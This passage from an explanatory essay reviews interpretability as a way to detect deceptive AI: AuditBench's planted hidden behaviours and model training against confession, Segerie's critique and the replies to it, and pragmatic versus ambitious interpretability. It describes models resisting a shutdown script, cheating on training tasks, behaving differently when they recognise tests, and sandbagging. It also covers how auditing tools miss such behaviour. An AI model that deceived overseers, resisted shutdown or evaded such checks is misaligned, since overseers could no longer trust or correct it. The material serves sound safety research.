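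That is an advantage, but Anthropic concludes that its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. Only one team lacked the data, so nobody can separate the effect of the data from the teams' skill. The test also had an unusually convenient solution, because the training data included a set of documents that explained what was wrong with the model, and a real model's training data may not include one.

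### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead and tested it on many more models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, or inventing citations about AI safety.

For each behaviour, they made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained two on example conversations that displayed the behaviour and two on documents that described it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a standard method or a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions. This gave 56 models.

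The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It generated up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model in each condition, or 896 runs per condition.

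| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box methods that take the model out of its usual role. Text completion has the model continue raw text, user sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own, and prefilling puts words at the start of its answer. These tools worked well when another language model produced a varied set of inputs and ran them all, but none of them helped when the agent had to produce the inputs itself.

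The effect of the five white-box tools varied with how the models were trained. Under the standard training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents, and made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Under the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained models. Each of the four groups contains 14 models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

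SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types. They did help with one model, which had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent exposed this in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone, and in 8 with an SAE. The features it saw concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance on any one model, but Sheshadri and colleagues had 56 models to choose an example from. Other methods did better on this model, with prefilling and text completion with automatic prompts each succeeding in 15 runs, and activation oracles, which describe activations in ordinary language, succeeding in 14.

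In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this. With user sampling, the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the team had trained the model.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

Some tools revealed a model's behaviour without helping the agent identify it. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and suggests three causes.

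In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway.

Tools could also distract the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. When the agent had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program, it questioned the model only about a third as often as usual. It succeeded in 30.9 per cent of those runs, a lower rate than with chat alone.

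The agent also sometimes failed to interpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. An SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. This fits Casper's view that coming up with a hypothesis is harder than testing one. The agent had the same trouble without white-box evidence, when it misread a plain description of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation.

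These results therefore depend partly on the agent. Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same features. Sheshadri and his co-authors expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

The SAE tool was also more limited than its best rivals because it showed features from 50 fixed, general prompts, whereas the agent could give hints to the program that wrote inputs for the black-box tools. If a behaviour concerns Russian foreign policy and none of the 50 prompts mentions it, the relevant features may never become active. A fairer comparison would let the agent choose the prompts for both kinds of tool.

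### Planted faults and natural ones

A fault that researchers plant is probably easier to find than one that develops by itself. Training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations. A goal that emerged gradually over months of training might not leave such a concentrated trace. The success rates in these studies may therefore overstate how well every kind of tool would detect faults that weren't planted.

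It is less clear which kind of tool planting favours. The readable traces it leaves should help white-box methods. Sheshadri and co-authors cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues, in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. However, this white-box method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and its success may depend on the fine-tuning having been narrow.

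Using documents to plant a hidden behaviour also gives black-box methods an advantage. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its hidden behaviour may reproduce them when asked to continue a piece of text. Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded on 86.6 per cent of runs with document-trained models after the standard training against confession, and on 82.6 per cent after the stronger kind. Its overall rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies a rate of only about 31 per cent for models trained on conversations. Much of its lead therefore comes from models whose training data described the hidden behaviour, and an AI that became deceptive by itself would not necessarily have been trained on a description of its deception.

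The most difficult models were those trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. On these models, no black-box or white-box tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat. If natural faults are more like the ones in these models, black-box methods would have little advantage over white-box ones, because no method would work well.

Another reason not to generalise from the black-box lead is that the models in *AuditBench* show their behaviour whenever a suitable situation arises, so an auditor can discover it by asking the right questions. A deceptively aligned model would avoid misbehaving while it thought anyone was watching. In a somewhat similar test, an auditing game on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests of ability), auditors with only black-box access could not identify the sandbagging models. To find out what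 white-box tools add in such cases, researchers could plant a behaviour that no prompt available to the auditors triggers, and withhold both the training data and the original model.

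## What interpretability should aim for if the critiques hold

Interpretability researchers pursue at least three aims, and a critique that seriously undermines one may hardly affect another. For example, a sparse autoencoder that performs worse than a simple probe may be a poor auditing tool but still help scientists understand neural networks.

| Aim | What success would require | Critiques that do the most damage |
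|---|---|---|
| Complete understanding of a model | An explanation with no gap large enough to hide a dangerous mechanism | Missing mechanisms, unfaithful explanations, the labour needed at scale |
| Useful partial evidence | Better decisions than people would make without the evidence | Weak results against simpler methods, unknown error rates |
| Scientific knowledge, with no promised application | True and general claims about networks | Cherry-picked examples, interpretability illusions |

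Toy tasks are a serious problem for people who hope to explain a whole commercial model. They are much less of a problem for scientists, who can learn a great deal from simple systems, as geneticists did from fruit flies.

### Segerie's case for doing without interpretability

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through 20 reasons Neel Nanda had listed for expecting interpretability to reduce the risks from AI, and rejected most of them. His main claim in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is that other methods would probably work better for anything people want to do with interpretability, especially countering deceptive alignment.

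Segerie considered auditing models for deception out of reach. In the later dialogue *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he complains that nobody has properly specified how to do it. Looking at random parts of a model clearly isn't enough, and attempts to list the features of vision models hadn't worked very well. Deception might also be spread so widely through a model that no single part is deceptive.

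He also doubted that a successful audit would achieve much. A developer who finds deception still has to remove it, and retraining without understanding what went wrong will probably produce the same result. If the developer shelves the model instead, a less careful competitor may build a similar one. These points apply to any test for deception, so they don't favour other methods over interpretability. Clear evidence of deception might also persuade competitors or governments to act.

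Segerie preferred to make deception unlikely, or at least easy to see. He expected the first human-level systems to do much of their planning in a written chain of thought, which people could monitor more easily than activations. He also suggested building capable systems from smaller language models that send each other messages in plain English. He admitted that this would probably be very hard to engineer and that developers might never use it.

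Nanda described a case that supports Segerie's view in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. While working through maths problems, some models had interfered with a script meant to shut them down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Nanda's team first read the models' reasoning, which suggested that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The resistance disappeared when the researchers added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more, and they never needed to look at the activations.

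The chain of thought isn't always so informative. Nanda also worked on a study in which models sometimes answered yes both when asked whether magnesium has a larger atomic number than aluminium and when asked the reverse. The models gave an argument for each answer without mentioning that the order of the question had influenced it. One researcher, whom Segerie quoted on the difficulty of detecting deception with interpretability, replied that the alternatives seemed even harder to him, partly because a model needn't write its deception down.

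Besides questioning whether the methods work, Segerie worried that interpretability could give people a false sense of control, and that it reinforced the idea that developers must build dangerous systems and then align them. He also thought that too many junior researchers were choosing it over other safety work. He later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect and that he was more optimistic about the field, mainly because of SAEs and representation engineering. He stood by his view of the priorities, however. The disappointing SAE results of 2025 weaken one of his reasons for optimism.

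A different reason to update, according to a commenter, was that OpenAI had since used an SAE on a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat at its training tasks. The model showed no misalignment on the main evaluation, but a feature associated with toxic characters was more active than in the original model. The SAE provided partial evidence that the behavioural test missed, but this falls well short of detecting deceptive alignment, because a more active feature doesn't show what the model is trying to do.

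### Research whose uses nobody can predict

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, strongly disagreed with Segerie's way of judging research. He argued that asking for a detailed account of the benefits is a mistake because major discoveries open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Nobody, in his view, could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was. He thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning and that this was reason enough to do it, though he agreed that junior researchers probably gave it too much weight.

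Segerie replied that this would justify almost any research, and that people still have to compare the difficulties and benefits of different research directions. Another commenter thought researchers who want a theory of deep learning should work on one directly. The theory would predict what networks learn, and interpretability would help find where its predictions fail. Ngo doubted that existing theories of this kind included enough about the real world to explain why networks succeed.

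A third participant in that exchange pointed to a finding that such a theory would have to explain. A network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. This is a scientific discovery even if it doesn't make any model safer.

Scientific knowledge might still help safety indirectly. A commenter observed that people who agree that current models probably aren't deceptively aligned often disagree about why. For example, one person might credit the training data, while another might credit the models' limited ability to plan. These explanations lead to different predictions about future models and different safety plans, so even a rough understanding of today's models could be valuable if it showed which explanation was right.

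At least one good example supports Ngo's point about unpredictable benefits. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of language model, by showing what earlier models of its kind lacked. But the benefit was a more capable architecture, and Segerie had warned that interpretability might speed up AI development as well as safety research.

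Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a more practical defence. Speaking for himself, he described the company's interpretability work mainly as a bet on new "affordances", meaning things researchers can do with a model, such as reading or changing a particular representation. Others could then use these to build or improve alignment techniques. On this view, an interpretability tool doesn't need to solve the whole problem of deception, but someone must eventually find a use for it.

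Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, later answered what he saw as the strongest general objections in Segerie's post. To show that interpretability is hopeless, he argued, a critic must show that it would fail in the vast majority of plausible futures. One plausible story in which it succeeds is therefore enough to refute a blanket objection. He gave several:

- A model could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could find it, but training produces only certain kinds of network. Engineers can likewise prove things about many useful programs, although no method works for every possible program.
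- A complete account of every neuron may be impossible, but engineers can tell whether a bridge is stable without tracking every crystal in its steel. If deception is a large-scale behaviour of a network, researchers might check for it without understanding the small-scale details.
- Useful methods may not arrive in time, but researchers already have many ways to examine models. He compared them to early twentieth-century physicists, who had new ways to study atoms but didn't yet know which of their findings were fundamental.

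The bridge analogy works only if deception has a recognisable form at the larger scale. Soares's story about the AI that gets around its reviewers suggests that it might not, since each step of the plan looks like ordinary problem-solving. Vaintrob didn't claim that any of his stories was more than 50 per cent likely, and concluded only that some fundamental interpretability research is worth doing. That seems right, but the possibility that a method works isn't enough reason for an auditor to rely on it.

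### Pragmatic interpretability

By the time of the interview, Nanda had gone from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to seeing it as a "high chance of medium big deal". He had already argued that it would not reliably find deceptive AI. In December 2025 his team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering, and it described its new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

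The new approach starts with a "North Star", a meaningful step towards making advanced AI go well. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models and that should indicate whether they are getting closer. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals, and develop new methods only if those fail.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, because it had become better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to weaken this awareness. They made the vector $v$ in much the same way as the direction in the sleeper-agent probe, from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it from the model's activations:

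$a' = a - \alpha v$

Here $a$ is the model's current activation, $a'$ is the altered activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time with the vector subtracted. The researchers' understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, and SAEs did no better than this simple method.

This seems to be the strongest argument for the pragmatic approach, since partial understanding exposed a problem that the ordinary tests no longer detected. The 8 per cent figure is still hard to interpret. The true rate could be higher, because the vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness. But changing activations can also cause misbehaviour unrelated to awareness, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One useful control would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour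 rises as much.

The team also turned to proxy tasks because of its own experience with SAEs. For much of 2024, it had measured progress by how accurately an SAE with a given sparsity reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful, or for what. The team got a much clearer answer to a practical question by testing SAE probes on new kinds of harmful request.

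The argument depends partly on how soon very advanced AI will arrive. Nanda's team wants research to produce useful results within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if such AI arrives in two to five. Someone confident that it is several decades away has less reason to give up on slower work. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. The team does allow for curiosity, but suggests exploring for no more than about two weeks before looking for a task that can validate the findings.

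### When task scores replace understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) objects that this approach combines the disadvantages of two kinds of research. Interpretability researchers spend time and money working with a model's internals, then have to outperform competitors who skip that work. If a better score is the only result that counts, research that explains how models work will be abandoned whenever a simpler method scores higher. Yogesh would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving a chosen measure.

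An older result that Nanda discussed with Wiblin shows that an edit to a model can seem to work without replacing the original fact. Researchers edited a language model so that it located the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to work well, because the model also gave directions to the tower that involved taking a train to Rome. But later work suggested that such edits add a very strong association with Rome without deleting the original fact. If someone told the model that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it could answer "Rome".

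A developer might want to remove knowledge of biological weapons from a model before publishing its weights. If the edit only masks the knowledge, the model may seem to have forgotten it when tested, but someone with the weights may be able to recover it. So the developer needs to know how the edit works as well as how the model scores.

However, a further test, the question about Obama, exposed the problem. Google DeepMind similarly argues that a proxy task can measure understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model acts deceptively could predict the smallest prompt change that would stop it, then test that prediction. Yogesh's objection is much stronger against researchers who only try to beat a baseline than against those who make such predictions.

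Proxy tasks can also stop measuring what researchers care about. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends repeatedly looking for ways the task and the goal might diverge, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, criticises the framework for not explaining how a researcher would notice a divergence. Noticing one is particularly hard for deceptive alignment, because nobody has a confirmed natural example to check the proxy against.

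Orgad and her co-authors take a middle position. They want researchers to judge interpretability partly by whether it leads people to make decisions outside the field that they wouldn't otherwise have made. They ask how precisely a paper describes the action it recommends and how well that action has been tested. A paper that says only that its findings could inform safety research does badly on both criteria. A stronger paper would present a specific edit that fixes a fault, beats prompting and fine-tuning, and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

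Many papers apparently don't meet this standard. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues don't want to apply the standard to everything, though. They call exploratory work essential and cite David Bau's defence of curiosity-driven research, in which he argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful.

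### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, made the opposite case in 2025, speaking for himself and not for his team. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, summarises his main argument as the claim that partial understanding can't guarantee that the next generation of systems will be safe, and that only full understanding can rule out hidden faults or deceptive reasoning. For example, if the steering vector method used on Sonnet 4.5 failed on a later model, researchers who didn't know why it had worked might not notice.

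Gao plans to make progress measurable by starting with lenient tests and replacing them with stricter ones as methods improve. One kind of test checks whether people can use a feature's description to predict when the feature will be active. Another checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears without the circuit and survives when only the circuit is left. Success on a lenient test doesn't show that anyone can pass a strict one, but researchers could at least see if progress stalled.

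Nanda's team agrees that more ambitious work might succeed with enough time and doesn't want it to stop. But it disagrees about how to measure progress, and thinks ambitious work should also have to show results on practical tasks. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and doubt that a large model has any explanation short enough for a person to understand. One critic told Gao that the two of them might not disagree much about what to do, but disliked the habit of describing the benefits of a probably impossible goal and then proposing to achieve it.

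Barez and colleagues rate the ambitious approach as highly robust to deception and the pragmatic one as moderately robust. These ratings are their judgements, not experimental results, and the higher one seems to describe what complete understanding would provide. They also report that Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of that.

Their survey includes an example of how hard it is to know when an explanation is complete. In 2023, one team explained the algorithm that small networks had learned for group operations, a family of mathematical problems that includes modular addition. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that covered them. This is healthy scientific progress, but it should worry anyone who would have certified a model as safe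 based on the 2023 explanation.

### Claiming more than the evidence supports

Casper suggested in 2024 that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's interpretability agenda, and his criticism was partly about this gap between scientific progress and safety. He thought the company promoted each new result as a breakthrough while adding that more work remained. He also complained that its SAE paper didn't mention earlier work on interpretability illusions, and that Anthropic avoided peer review, which might have caught such omissions.

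Casper partly blamed this publicity for the a16z memo, which acknowledged that safety advocates often describe AI models as black boxes but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". No published research came close to supporting this, and Nanda accused the firm of lying to governments. Chris Olah had told the *New York Times*, in an article about the paper Casper was criticising, that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us".

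The defence is convincing about the memo, since writing a careful statement doesn't make someone responsible for everyone who ignores it. But its caveats don't show whether safety was a good reason for doing the work, which was Casper's main question. He had little evidence about Anthropic's motives, and its researchers could sincerely have expected safety benefits that hadn't yet appeared.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for holding interpretability to an unusually high standard because one of its main purposes is to detect subtle and dangerous failures, which makes overestimating what it can do especially bad. For example, someone who overrates a test for deception may release a deceptive model.

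Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report how much of a model they examined. If an analysis covered 30 per cent of a model's computations, the statement "We found no deception circuit" would be true, but many readers would take it to mean that there wasn't one. A better report would name the components the researchers searched and the methods they used, and say that the other 70 per cent was unexamined. However, researchers often have no good way to calculate such a percentage.

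### Adding one imperfect safeguard to another

The survey is cautious overall, although most of the people who wrote it have worked on interpretability. It says that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and calls this assumption "largely untested". It recommends using interpretability as one safeguard alongside others, including behavioural tests, safety training and monitoring. It also warns that interpretability could draw money and researchers away from measures that would reduce risk sooner.

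Nanda describes this layering of imperfect safeguards with the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention, in which each slice has holes but a stack may have none that go all the way through. Under this model, interpretability has to meet a lower standard, but a new method helps only if it catches failures that existing safeguards miss.

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 of every 100 deceptive models, and that a probe misses 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together will miss about 10. They will miss none if the probe catches all 20 models that the tests miss, but will still miss 20 if the probe misses those models too. The probe alone is worse than the tests in all three cases, so an auditor couldn't decide whether to add it by comparing their success rates.

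Methods that read internals may make different mistakes from behavioural tests, as the feature in GPT-4o did, but a sufficiently capable model might defeat both. Barez and colleagues suggest that models might learn to represent information in ways that resist analysis, much as some already behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers could begin to measure how far the methods' mistakes overlap by running several methods on the same set of deliberately deceptive models and counting how many each method catches that all the others miss.
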